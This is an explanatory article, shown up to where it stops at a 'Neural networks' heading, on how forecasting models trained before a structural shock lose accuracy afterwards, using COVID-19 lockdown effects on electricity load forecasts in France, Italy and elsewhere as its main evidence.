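# Do forecasting models trained before a structural shock stay accurate afterwards? Evidence from COVID-19

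## What does it mean for a forecasting model to stay accurate after a shock?

A forecasting model is a formula or algorithm that uses quantities known today to predict something not yet known, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's hotel bookings. Forecasters fit it to data from a past period, the training period, and then apply it to days outside that period. This works as long as the outcome still depends on the known quantities in the same way. In March 2020 governments in much of the world closed workplaces, schools and shops to slow the spread of COVID-19, and the models then in use had been trained on years without such closures. Economists had long studied the general problem, which they call forecast failure, and power companies, hotels and hospitals all faced it within the same few weeks of the lockdowns.

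Electricity demand, or load, is the running example here. Grids can store little power, so producers plan tomorrow's output from a forecast of tomorrow's load. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, use a typical model, a generalised additive model (GAM). It adds up one smooth curve for each predictor, meaning a quantity that is known when the forecast is made and used to produce it. Their predictors include the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature (current and averaged over preceding days), and the load one day and one week earlier. They trained the model on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and used it from September 2019. They gave it observed temperatures, although a power company would have only forecasts, so that errors in the weather forecast would not affect the comparison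 between models.

Write $y_t$ for the load at time $t$ and $x_t$ for the predictors. Then

$$y_t = m(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad m(x) = E[\,y_t \mid x_t = x\,].$$

The function $m$ is the dependence, meaning the expected load for given predictor values. The remainder $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that averages zero and that no forecaster using these predictors can foresee. Training a model means estimating $m$.

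### Four things a shock can change

In a simplified country, load in gigawatts is $40 + 1.0h$ plus noise, where $h$ is degrees of cold, or how far the day's temperature falls below, say, 18 °C. A structural shock is an event, such as a lockdown, that may change how the outcome comes about. It can affect this country in four ways.

A shock can change the predictors without changing the line that relates load to $h$. A warm spring brings many days near $h = 5$ and few near $h = 25$, so average load drops, but the old model is as accurate as before on each day. This is a predictor shift. It reduces accuracy only when the new predictor values lie outside the training data, where a flexible model has no evidence about the line. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) shows machine-learning models that could hardly predict beyond the range of their training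 data when the series kept rising.

The shock can also lower the whole line, say to $34 + 1.0h$, because factories that ran in all weathers have closed. The old forecast is then 6 GW too high every day. This is called a level shift. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates real shifts of similar size, 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, using a load model supplied with the lockdown dates.

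The slope may also change, perhaps to $40 + 1.2h$, because people at home heat rooms that used to stay cold until evening. The old forecast is then right at $h = 0$ but 6 GW too low at $h = 30$. Finally, the line may stay the same while the noise grows. The old forecast remains the best single guess, but its typical error is larger and any range stated around it is too narrow. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) treats this as a separate cause of failure, in which the predictive relation is stable but the outcome has become more variable.

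Only the level shift and the changed slope are structural breaks, because only they change the dependence itself. Whether a break occurs also depends on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that there is no break for a model that already contains the right terms for the new regime, the period in which the new dependence holds. A load model with a lockdown indicator and its correct coefficient would have stayed accurate in March 2020, but nobody had data from past lockdowns to estimate that coefficient.

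Shocks rarely keep to one kind of change. Suppose that both the level and the slope move, and load after the shock is $34 + 1.2h$. The outcome minus the old forecast is then

$$(34 + 1.2h) - (40 + 1.0h) = -6 + 0.2h.$$

The old model's forecast is 6 GW too high at $h = 0$, 4 GW too high at $h = 10$, correct at $h = 30$, and too low when it is colder than that. So how much accuracy the model appears to have lost depends on the weather during the test weeks.

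### Measuring the loss

With $n$ forecasts $\hat y_t$, the usual error measures are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac1n\sum|y_t-\hat y_t|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum(y_t-\hat y_t)^2},\qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum\left|\frac{y_t-\hat y_t}{y_t}\right|,$$

that is, the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error. The signed mean error, the average of $y_t - \hat y_t$, shows whether the forecasts lean to one side. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast's stated range. The table applies all of these to the old model after the shock, leaving out the noise, on three mild days and three very cold ones, with a stated range of 2 GW either side of the forecast.

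| | Mild days ($h$ = 0, 5, 10) | Very cold days ($h$ = 25, 30, 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual load (GW) | 34, 40, 46 | 64, 70, 76 |
| Old model's forecast (GW) | 40, 45, 50 | 65, 70, 75 |
| Mean error (GW) | −5.0 | 0 |
| MAE (GW) | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| RMSE (GW) | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| MAPE | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Interval coverage | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The model would fail an evaluation in May and pass one in a very cold January, although the break is the same in both columns.

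The measures can also disagree. RMSE reacts more than MAE to a few very bad days because squaring gives large misses extra weight. Hewamalage and colleagues add that tuning a model to squared error targets the mean of the possible outcomes, while tuning it to absolute error targets their median. The two differ when outcomes are skewed. MAPE allows comparison between a large country and a small one. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports that most textbooks recommend it, but also notes warnings against it in some circumstances. MAPE needs caution after a shock that shrinks the outcome, because it divides each error by the outcome, so the same error becomes a larger percentage. Obst and colleagues report that, for a model that used only past load, RMSE fell slightly between the months before the French lockdown and its first month, from 3,341 to 3,248 MW, while MAPE rose from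 4.10% to 5.44%. Where an outcome nearly vanishes, as tourist arrivals did, MAPE loses its meaning. A forecast of 1,000 visitors when 10 arrive is off by 9,900%.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval, and it should match the stated level, such as 90% for a 90% interval. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, found that intervals tend to be too narrow even in ordinary times, partly because forecasters compute them as if the fitted model were true and would stay true. After a break, coverage can fall much further below the stated level. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, reports that a 90% interval fixed before Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021 covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. In a simulation in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series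 Forecasting* (2025), a shift in the mean had a smaller effect, reducing the coverage of several kinds of 90% interval to between 81% and 84%.

High coverage does not prove that a model is still accurate, because its intervals may be so wide that they are nearly useless. If the training data include the break, the model treats it as noise and widens its intervals. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the 80% intervals of classical methods became so wide on series with a simulated break that they covered 97% to almost 100% of outcomes.

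The measured effect of a shock depends on what the post-shock error is compared with. Forecasters call it a forecast breakdown when a model's errors in use are significantly worse than its errors on its training data. This comparison exaggerates the shock's effect because the model's parameters were chosen to fit the training data. Chatfield notes that errors on new data usually have a much larger variance even without a shock. A better baseline is the model's error in a period after training and before the shock. Obst and colleagues use September 2019 to mid-March 2020, though their baseline is then mostly winter and their lockdown period spring. No pre-shock baseline can warn of the shock itself, and Hewamalage and colleagues observe that if a sudden break lies ahead and the data contain none, even the most careful testing procedure will grossly understate the future error.

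Forecast errors also grow when the noise grows, so a detected breakdown is not sufficient reason to abandon a model whose dependence still holds (*Structural Breaks in Time Series*, 2018). Formal tests of whether the dependence has changed need to be discussed separately.

### Unchanged, refitted and adaptive models

After a shock, "the model" can mean three things. An unchanged model keeps its pre-shock parameters, a refitted model is the same model estimated again with newer data, and an adaptive model revises its parameters after every observation.

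The error of the unchanged model shows how much of the old relationship between the predictors and the outcome survived, but only imperfectly, because an unchanged model may still receive new predictor values. The French model, for example, uses yesterday's load as a predictor, so when load falls, the forecast also falls part of the way.

Refitting tests whether the same form of model can describe the new period, and the result depends on which data are used. Suppose the forecaster in the simplified country pools equal numbers of days from before and after the shock, with the same spread of weather in each. The fitted line is the average of the two, $37 + 1.1h$. At $h = 10$ it is 2 GW too high for the present, half the old model's error, and it would be 2 GW too low if the old regime came back. An adaptive model's score shows how well a forecasting service would have done if it had run throughout,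 which is what a grid operator cares about most. Obst and colleagues describe a trade-off between reacting quickly to a change and behaving well in stable periods, since a model that follows every surprise will also follow noise. A good score for an adaptive model in April 2020 is thus no evidence that the pre-2020 dependence held, because the dependence may have changed and the model adjusted quickly.

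### Why shifts in level do most of the harm

The econometricians Clements and Hendry argue that some breaks harm forecasts more than others. They list seven sources of forecast error: level shifts during the forecast period, changes in slopes, a wrongly specified level in the training data, wrongly specified slopes, mismeasured data at the time of the forecast, uncertainty in the estimated parameters, and noise. Errors from most of these sources average out to zero or close to it, but errors from a level shift do not.

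Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, give the algebra. With one predictor, write the dependence around the predictor's average $\kappa$:

$$y_t = \theta + \beta(x_t - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $\theta$ is the average outcome. Let $\theta$ move to $\theta^*$ and $\beta$ to $\beta^*$ while $x_t$ keeps its average $\kappa$ and its variance $\sigma_x^2$. The unchanged model's error is $(\theta^*-\theta) + (\beta^*-\beta)(x_t-\kappa) + \varepsilon_t$, and its mean square is

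$$(\theta^*-\theta)^2 + (\beta^*-\beta)^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

The shift in level biases every forecast in the same direction until someone re-estimates $\theta$. The change in slope makes some forecasts too high and others too low, so it adds only to the scatter of the errors. In the simplified country, suppose that cold averages 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. Average load falls from 50 to 46, which adds $4^2 = 16$ to the mean squared error, and the steeper slope adds $0.2^2 \times 25 = 1$.

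A shock biases a model's forecasts when it changes the average outcome, which can stay the same even if the intercept changes. If cold averaged 30 degrees in this country, average load would be 70 both before and after the shock, and the forecasts would show no bias, even though the intercept drops from 40 to 34. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, makes the same distinction and uses a simulation to show that an apparently huge change can matter little. He simulated two series that each depend on both series' previous values, a small vector autoregression (VAR). Halfway through a sample of 120 periods, he reversed the sign of almost every coefficient while keeping the averages at zero. Over 1,000 repetitions, standard tests at the 5% level detected the break less than a quarter of the time.

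Hendry's formulas also apply to models that forecast from past values. If a model puts weight $\pi$ on yesterday's value, an unmodelled shift of size $\Delta$ in the average gives a mean error of $(1-\pi^k)\Delta$ for a forecast $k$ days ahead. With $\pi = 0.8$ and a fall of 6 GW, the forecast is on average 1.2 GW too high one day ahead and 4.7 GW too high a week ahead. The error persists for as long as the model's parameters stay fixed, because its forecasts keep returning towards the old average load. Studies of the same shock that use different horizons will therefore report very different losses of accuracy.

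For the macroeconomic series they study, this reasoning led Clements and Hendry to recommend simply forecasting that the latest change will repeat. After a break, this rule can beat a carefully built model because the latest observation already reflects the break, whatever caused it. However, the rule also carries noise from the latest observation into the forecast, which doubles the noise's contribution to the error variance. It cannot predict a break, so its advantage begins only after one has happened.

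The argument has two weaknesses that matter for 2020. First, Castle and colleagues state the no-bias result for predictor averages that shift along with the slopes, but it holds only if the forecaster re-centres the predictors on their new averages. An unchanged model still measures cold from the old $\kappa$, so if the average moves to $\kappa^*$ while average load does not change, its forecasts are off by $\beta(\kappa^*-\kappa)$. Second, errors from a changed slope cancel only over a period in which the predictors range around their usual average, and an eight-week spring lockdown is not such a period. In those weeks a changed response to cold looks like a shift in level and causes equally large forecast errors. Hendry's ranking also applies only to forecasts. Someone who uses the slope itself, for instance to work out how much extra capacity a cold snap will require, is misled by a change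 that hardly shows up in the average error.

### COVID-19 as a test

The lockdowns are easier to study than most structural breaks because their start dates are known. Italy's began on 9 March 2020 and France's at midday on 17 March, though Obst and colleagues start their lockdown period on the 16th because behaviour had already changed. Researchers can train a model on data that end well before the lockdowns, then test it on later data without updating it. The lockdowns also affected many fields at once and to different degrees, so researchers can test whether larger shocks reduce accuracy more. The pandemic also drew attention to the problem. The engineering association IEEE hosted a competition on day-ahead load forecasting after COVID, using data from an undisclosed place where demand changed visibly in March 2020. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and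 Goude, 2021) describes the competition, and the third-placed entry, *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021), notes that forecasting was still complicated months after the shutdowns.

The COVID-19 evidence is broad, but it all comes from one event. French and Italian electricity load, for example, reflect the same virus and similar stay-at-home orders a week apart. Obst and colleagues rely on this similarity when they use Italian data to correct French forecasts. More series like these reduce uncertainty about how lockdowns affected forecasts, but we learn much less from them about the effects of the next shock. The COVID-19 shock was also sudden and largely temporary, and French load returned almost to its earlier level soon after restrictions ended. A method that did well in 2020 may have done so because it suits a steep fall followed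 by a recovery. An energy-price crisis or a slow change in working habits could favour a different method.

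## How did lockdowns and remote work change what the predictors meant?

Temperature is the only predictor in the French load model that causes people to use electricity. The day of the week, the time of day and the load on previous days help the forecast because they correlate with what people are doing. Before 2020, offices, schools and factories were open on Tuesdays, so a model could use the day of the week without data on whether they were open. Lockdowns changed what people did at a given hour on a given day of the week.

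### Day of the week

French and Italian electricity load is normally high from Monday to Friday, lower on Saturday and lowest on Sunday. Obst and colleagues compared Tuesday and Saturday load curves from before and during the lockdowns and found that in both countries the shape of the daily curve had moved closer to that of a Saturday. *Real-time estimation of the short-run impact of COVID-19 on economic activity* (2020) shows that in weeks 12 to 16 of 2020, during lockdown, Italy used about as much electricity on weekdays as it had on weekends in 2015 to 2019, and even less on weekends.

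Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because Italian demand falls every spring. Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, removed the seasonal part by fitting a load model that allowed breaks after 1 March 2020. They then simulated load 10,000 times with the estimated breaks and again with the breaks set to zero. In the week of 30 March, the gap between Saturday and Sunday load in Italy was much smaller than it would have been without the shutdown. In Germany, load was lower but the weekly pattern was almost the same.

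Workdays came to look more like weekends where electricity demand fell further. In *Power and the Pandemic*, Buechler, Powell and colleagues (2020) estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic, given the weather and the calendar, in 53 countries and regions with daily data, and grouped these by the depth and timing of the shortfall. At the lowest point, demand was down 26% in Italy and India, 12% in a group of 23 that includes much of Europe, Brazil and New Zealand, 7% in a group with Japan and many North American regions, and 2% in a group with Scandinavia, Australia and Florida. In the two hardest-hit groups, workday curves in April 2020 resembled weekend curves from the Aprils of 2016 to 2019. (The hourly curves for the 26% group cover only Italy, because India reports only daily totals.) Some members of the 7% group showed the same change, but most of the 2% group did not.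 The day of the week therefore lost much of its old meaning as a predictor in models for Italy, but little of it in models for Sweden.

### Time of day, at home and at work

The French model consists of 48 models, one for each half-hour, so the coefficients of the 7 am model reflect what people usually do at 7 am. On a normal Italian Sunday, the load at that hour is already about 2.5 GW, or 10%, above its night level. In the lockdown week it was still at the night level, and Narajewski and Ziel suggest that Italians were sleeping longer. National Grid's *4 ways lockdown life affected UK electricity use* describes a similar "lockdown lie-in" in Britain. The Italian morning peak flattened, while the evening peak held up and became the highest point of every day. France, Spain and Poland showed a similar pattern. Buechler and colleagues found that where demand had peaked in the morning, the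 peak moved to late morning in France, Germany and Spain, and to the evening in Italy, Belgium and Britain. A lockdown therefore caused a separate structural break in each of the 48 half-hourly models, and the breaks were larger at breakfast time than in the evening.

The curve changed shape because total load combines homes and businesses, which moved in opposite directions. Burleyson, Rahman and colleagues, in *Changes in Electricity Load Profiles Under COVID-19*, used separate smart-meter data for homes and businesses, covering more than 3.8 million customers of an Illinois utility. Businesses used 16% less electricity on weekdays in April 2020 than a year earlier, but their daily curve kept its shape. Homes used 12% more, and their load rose more slowly in the morning, stayed higher at midday and climbed about half as steeply towards the evening peak. From the third week of March, weekday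 curves for homes matched the previous year's weekend curves. Both percentages partly reflect ordinary weather differences between the two years.

The same shift happened across the United States. Cicala, in *Powering work from home*, reports that residential electricity use rose 7.9%, while commercial use fell 6.9% and industrial use fell 8.0%. The earlier working paper of the same title, which covers only the second quarter of 2020, reports a 10% rise in residential use and falls of 12% in commercial and 14% in industrial use. It also finds that Texas homes used 16% more during working hours. NBER's summary of the working paper, *Working from Home’s Impact on Electricity Use in the Pandemic*, reports that Texas homes largely lost their old pattern of an early-morning rise, a daytime dip and an evening peak.

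The changes in home and business use offset each other, so total load can hide them. If homes and businesses each used half the electricity, the Illinois changes would lower total load by only 2%. *Multiscale Effects Masked the Impact of COVID-19 on Electricity Consumption*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Burleyson's team works, found that state totals hid the effect of the pandemic. In one grid operator's totals, weekdays no longer looked like weekends after June, although home load curves still did that summer. A steady total is therefore weak evidence that load still depends on the predictors in the same way.

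### Yesterday's load and last week's

Yesterday's load reflects the current level of demand, whatever its cause. But demand also depends on the day of the week, so the French model gives yesterday's load seven different weights, one for each day being forecast. The Monday weight, for instance, is applied to Sunday's load and must account for people going back to work. The model applies a further weight to the load one week earlier.

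Obst and colleagues adjusted the old coefficients to the first month of lockdown, a procedure called fine-tuning. Only the coefficients on past load changed noticeably. They fell for working days, most of all Monday, and rose for the weekend, especially Saturday. The coefficient on last week's load also fell.

An example that ignores the model's other terms shows why. Suppose load used to rise from 50 GW on Sunday to 60 GW on Monday, and to fall from 60 GW on Friday to 54 GW on Saturday. The weight on the previous day's load is then 60/50 = 1.2 for Monday and 54/60 = 0.9 for Saturday. In lockdown, suppose Sunday's load is 46 GW and every other day's is 48 GW. The right weights are now 48/46 = 1.04 for Monday and 48/48 = 1.0 for Saturday. Because the old weights reflect a weekly pattern that no longer holds, they would forecast 55 GW for Monday, which is 7 GW too high, and 43 GW for Saturday,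 which is 5 GW too low. The weight on last week's load fell because demand was still declining in the first weeks, so a week-old figure was too high.

The example also explains why treating every lockdown day as a Saturday made the old model worse. The French team tried this because lockdown days looked like Saturdays, but the MAPE in the first month was 6.09%, compared with 4.83% for the unchanged model. The model's Saturday weight subtracts the usual drop from a busy Friday. During lockdown the previous day was already quiet, so the forecasts were too low. These low forecasts helped offset others that were too high, and including them in a weighted combination cut its error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

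The evidence that the weights on past load moved is stronger than the evidence that nothing else did. Fine-tuning adjusts the old coefficients in 50 to 100 small steps that reduce the error, and each step changes a coefficient in proportion to the size of its predictor. Past load runs to tens of thousands of megawatts, while a weekday indicator is 0 or 1, so steps small enough to keep the load weights stable would barely move the other coefficients. The paper describes no rescaling of the predictors for this method. Without rescaling, the average levels of the weekdays and the temperature curves would have stayed about the same with almost any data.

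The sample was also small, since the month contained each weekday only four or five times, and one of the Mondays was Easter Monday. The coefficients shown are for 8 to 8:30 pm, when the load curve had changed less than in the morning. A second method in the same paper, which puts all the effects on a common scale and lets each of them change, was about as accurate in that month, so comparing their accuracy does not show which coefficients really changed.

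### Temperature

Heating and cooling respond to the weather, but how much they add to demand also depends on which buildings people are in, so a home that is empty at 2 pm needs little cooling. According to PNNL, summer load in 2020 followed the day's temperature more closely and people's daily schedules less closely than before. *The Effects of Social Distancing on Electricity Demand Considering Temperature Dependency* finds an unprecedented correlation between demand and temperature in Saudi Arabia, where cooling is a large part of demand, and attributes it to the shift towards homes.

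The correlation between cold and load can rise even if each degree of cold adds no more load than before. In the simplified country of the previous section, each degree of cold adds 1 GW and the cold has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If everything else that moves the load has a standard deviation of 5 GW, the correlation between cold and load is 0.71. If closures make business demand steadier and halve that 5 GW, the correlation rises to 0.89, although a degree still adds exactly 1 GW. A forecaster would need to know how much load each degree adds, which is hard to estimate from the French spring. Narajewski and Ziel point out that the weather was relatively cold from 21 March to 2 April and that France has a lot of electric heating. The cold was therefore raising French load while the closures were lowering it.

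### Was a predictor missing?

These changes all happened because people were at home and many workplaces were shut. So perhaps the dependence never changed, and the models only lacked a predictor for where people were.

Let $z$ be the percentage by which workplace attendance is below normal, and suppose that load in the simplified country has always followed

$$\text{load} = 40 + 1.0h - 0.12z + 0.004zh .$$

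When $z = 0$, the formula gives $40 + 1.0h$, the line from before the shock. When $z = 50$, it gives $34 + 1.2h$, the line after the shock. A forecaster who sees only $h$ observes a structural break in both level and slope, but with $z$ as well would see the same formula throughout and a predictor shift in $z$.

No one could have estimated the effect of $z$ from data before 2020. The variance of an estimated coefficient on $z$ is roughly

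$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n\,\sigma_{z\mid x}^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\sigma_{z\mid x}^2$ is the part of the variation in $z$ that the other predictors do not already explain. Before 2020 people did stay at home more on some days than on others, but almost always on weekends and holidays, which the calendar terms already covered. That leaves $\sigma_{z\mid x}^2$ close to zero and the estimate useless, however many years of data the forecaster has.

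Pre-pandemic data did give some indication of how much a country's electricity demand would change. The published version of *Global changes in electricity consumption during COVID-19* (Buechler, Powell and colleagues, 2021) measured how much demand in each country used to fall on public holidays. Countries with larger holiday effects tended to have larger changes in 2020, with a correlation of 0.60. The share of electricity that went to commercial customers had no significant relation to the change. This fits the idea that a lockdown resembles a long run of holidays, and that a country's response to empty workplaces is fairly stable.

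Clements and Hendry's remark about models that already contain the right terms implies that any break can be described afterwards as a missing predictor. This can be tested only if the predictor can be measured. In 2020 Google and Apple published daily figures on people's movements, based on phone location data and requests for directions. Several teams added such data to electricity load models, and one used ordinary weekends as a substitute for the missing information.

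### Adding mobility data, or training on weekends

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, trained neural networks to forecast the next day's hourly load in twelve regions of the United States and Europe, and tested them on 1 to 15 May 2020. They report that their best model had errors 3.98 times smaller than a network trained on 2018 and 2019 data, but the two models differed in training period, predictors and type of network. A fairer comparison is between two networks trained on the same eleven weeks, from 15 February to 30 April 2020, one with mobility data and one without. The network with mobility data was more accurate in all twelve regions, by between 1 percentage point (Seattle) and almost 14 (Chicago).

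The team's best model also pooled regions. Groups of similar regions shared the network's first layers but kept their own final layers. Because regions reopened at different speeds, the pooled data had more variation in mobility than any one region's data, which was needed under the variance formula. Pooling cut the average error across the twelve regions from 5.4% to 3.1%.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, kept their old New York City models and added a correction. They regressed the models' errors during the pandemic on the previous day's mobility and added the predicted error to each new forecast from 21 March to the end of June. Updating the same models with new observations but no mobility data changed the errors by 0.1 points or less.

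Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, tried a substitute that needs no new data. They trained networks to forecast load in New York State using only weekends before the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020, and tested them on the ten weeks after it. All three types of network they tried had lower error than when trained on all days.

In the table, the last column shows how much of the rise in error since before the lockdown each method reversed.

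| Method and model | MAPE without it | MAPE with it | Rise in error reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility as a predictor, average of 12 regions (Chen and colleagues) | 11.31% | 5.41% | not reported |
| Mobility correction (Ruan and colleagues): neural network | 8.63% | 5.25% | 61% |
| Same: random forest | 8.20% | 6.15% | 38% |
| Same: support vector machine | 10.79% | 6.84% | 63% |
| Weekend training (Wang and Wang): fully connected network | 4.48% | 4.04% | 29% |
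| Same: LSTM, a network with memory | 5.32% | 3.85% | 70% |
| Same: GRU, a simpler network with memory | 4.85% | 4.13% | 35% |

The gains from adding mobility data support the missing-predictor explanation, but less strongly than they seem to. In the twelve-region study, the network without mobility data was a weak baseline. It was trained on eleven weeks, which is very little data for a five-layer network, and in seven of the twelve regions it did worse than the network trained on 2018 and 2019. Both networks trained on the eleven weeks also had much larger errors in the second test week than in the first.

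Mobility collapsed in March 2020 and stayed low, so it can act as a simple marker for lockdown, and any other series that changed at the same time might help a model as much. The New York City study partly tested this by also trying corrections based on electricity prices, which don't directly measure where people are. These worked nearly as well as the mobility corrections, with errors of 6.22%, 6.58% and 7.27% for the three models, so some of the gain probably came from removing the average bias. However, Buechler and colleagues found that small day-to-day changes in mobility tracked electricity use more finely than the official level of restrictions did, which suggests that mobility was more than a marker for lockdown.

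Wang and Wang also tested mobility data, and their results are the least favourable. They describe a slight improvement, but they compare all three networks with the LSTM's benchmark of 5.32%. Against its own benchmark, only the LSTM improved, from 5.32% to 5.21%, and the other two got worse. However, the test put the mobility data at a disadvantage by using them to replace the weather data instead of adding to them. Google's phone data are also poorly suited to training on weekends, because they measure mobility against a normal day of the same weekday. A normal Saturday and a normal Tuesday both score zero, so the old weekends contain no information about the effect of low mobility.

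### What mobility data cannot fix

A model that uses mobility data needs tomorrow's mobility to forecast tomorrow's load. Chen and colleagues note that mobility forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, did not exist, so they used the current day's figure. Ruan and colleagues used the previous day's. That works for a forecast one day ahead in the middle of a lockdown, when tomorrow will be much like today. It would not have worked for forecasting April's load in early March. For longer horizons, Chen and colleagues could only work through scenarios. They projected Seattle's load for July 2020 and January 2021, assuming either that mobility stayed at its current level or that it recovered to 90% of normal. In the January projection, unchanged mobility lowered the peak by more than 300 MW. Using mobility as a predictor therefore requires forecasting people's behaviour, and a sudden lockdown is as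 hard to foresee in mobility as in load.

The effect of mobility on demand can change. In Japan, *Causal impact of severe events on electricity demand* (2022) finds that more time at home was associated with lower demand in spring and early summer but higher demand in the heat of late August and September. A stable formula could produce both results if the effect of staying at home depends on temperature. In the simplified country, staying at home lowers the load on mild days and raises it when $h$ is above 30. But if a model fitted in April had a single fixed coefficient for mobility, that coefficient would have had the wrong sign by September.

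Other changes are harder to explain with the weather. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) finds that northern Italian load responded little to workplace mobility during the full lockdown, unlike in the phases after it, because the remaining industrial base load hardly varied. In *Impact of COVID-19 Measures on Short-Term Electricity Consumption*, López Prol and O (2020) likewise find that demand in Europe and the United States did not fall in proportion to the strictness of the measures. In phone data, workplace visits fell by about 50% almost everywhere, even in Florida, where Buechler and colleagues saw no visible change in electricity use. A model that uses workplace visits to predict demand would therefore need a separate coefficient for each region.

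Mobility and the other predictors also explained less of the change in demand as time went on. Buechler and colleagues related this change to restrictions, retail mobility, deaths, economic output and the commercial share of demand. Together these explained 50% of the variation up to late April 2020 but only 9% from then until October. The coefficient on mobility fell only modestly, from 0.069 to 0.052, so demand still moved with mobility, but factors outside the model now accounted for most of the variation.

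New Zealand imposed its strictest setting, Alert Level 4, in 2020 and again for two weeks in August 2021. *From Lockdowns to Red Lights* (Dong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 12% fall in demand for the first lockdown and estimates a fall of about 2.6% for the second, which is not statistically significant. A simple comparison with 2019 shows a fall of about 7% for the second lockdown and the week after it. By either measure, a model that had learned the effect of Level 4 in 2020 would have forecast too large a fall in 2021.

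## How much accuracy did electricity forecasts lose in the first lockdowns?

The French study by Obst and colleagues measures the loss most directly. It mainly tested ways of updating a load model, but it also scored several models that were left unchanged. Obst and colleagues trained the models on data up to August 2019 and tested them on three later periods: an ordinary one from 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020, one of abrupt change in behaviour from 16 March to 15 April, and one from 16 April to 7 June, when behaviour settled down and the lockdown ended.

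The table gives the MAPE and RMSE of three of the unchanged models. The first is the GAM described earlier. The second is ARIMA, a standard time-series model that uses only recent loads and its own recent errors. The third adds an ARIMA model of the GAM's errors to the GAM, so if the GAM's forecast was too high yesterday, today's forecast comes down somewhat.

| Unchanged model | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
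|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1.39%, 1,085 MW | 4.83%, 2,961 MW | 3.12%, 1,753 MW |
| GAM with ARIMA correction | 1.34%, 1,050 MW | 4.28%, 2,654 MW | 2.65%, 1,464 MW |
| ARIMA | 4.10%, 3,341 MW | 5.44%, 3,248 MW | 5.59%, 3,135 MW |

The GAM's percentage error was three and a half times its earlier value in the first month and still more than twice that value in the next seven weeks. ARIMA's error grew by only about a third, but the GAM was more accurate in all three periods.

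### Why the best model lost the most

Much of this contrast comes from how errors combine. If the lockdown added an error unrelated to those the models were already making, the mean squared errors would add up. The GAM's RMSE rose from 1,085 to 2,961 MW, which would imply an added error of about 2,755 MW. The same added error would raise ARIMA's RMSE from 3,341 to 4,330 MW, an increase of 30%, compared with 173% for the GAM. A ratio of errors therefore makes a poor model look robust, because its ordinary errors are already large.

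ARIMA's RMSE fell slightly, a better result than this calculation implies. Much of its usual error probably came from cold spells and calendar effects, which it has no predictors for. Cold spells probably mattered less in spring, and calendar effects probably mattered less in weeks when workdays and weekends had become more alike.

The GAM's extra predictors made its error 2.7 percentage points lower than the other model's before the lockdown, 0.6 points lower in the first month, and 2.5 points lower in the next seven weeks. What the GAM had learned about the calendar and the temperature was therefore mostly of little use for a month, then mostly useful again. For a company choosing between the two unchanged models in late March, the GAM was still the better choice, though by a small margin. The level of the error matters for that choice, while the increase in error is more informative about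 how much the relationship between demand and the predictors had changed.

### What the French design hides and reveals

The study used observed temperatures, so weather forecast errors did not contribute to the 4.83% error. But this also made the errors before the lockdown smaller than a power company's would have been, which makes the relative loss of accuracy look larger. For example, if weather forecasts had added an independent error of 600 MW in both periods, the GAM's RMSE would have risen from 1,240 to 3,021 MW, a factor of 2.4 rather than the 2.7 given by the study's own figures.

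The unchanged GAM also received fresh values of past load, which partly corrected its forecasts. Suppose a model puts a weight of 0.6 on yesterday's load and 0.1 on the load a week ago, and load drops by 6 GW and stays there. The forecast is 6 GW too high on the first day and 2.4 GW too high on the second. After a week the error settles at 1.8 GW, because the other 0.3 of the weight is on calendar and temperature terms that still imply the old level. Obst and colleagues saw this kind of lasting bias in their GAM, which kept over-predicting even with the ARIMA correction.

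The GAM's self-correction hardly reduced its error in the first month. Its RMSE was 3,005 MW on 16 and 17 March and 2,961 MW over the whole month. French load kept falling during the first weeks, so the previous day's load was always somewhat out of date. Without fresh load data the model would have done worse, and a week-ahead forecast, which cannot use the previous day's load, would have had larger errors than these one-day-ahead forecasts.

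The difference in season is harder to allow for. Load is lower in spring than in the mostly wintry baseline, which is partly why the GAM's MAPE grew more than its RMSE. Public holidays may also matter, because the model's equation has no term for them. The 197-day baseline contained four holidays, as did the 53 days from 16 April to 7 June, so unless the researchers excluded holidays, the later period would have been harder to forecast even without a lockdown. A second GAM trained to August 2018 and tested on the spring of 2019 would have given a fairer baseline. Obst and colleagues say that GAMs for French load usually have an error of around 1%, which would make the first month's error nearly five times the normal level.

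None of these effects is large enough to explain the loss of accuracy in the first month. The seven-week figure is less certain, because the holidays and the lower load account for an unknown part of the rise in error from 1.39% to 3.12%.

### Neural networks

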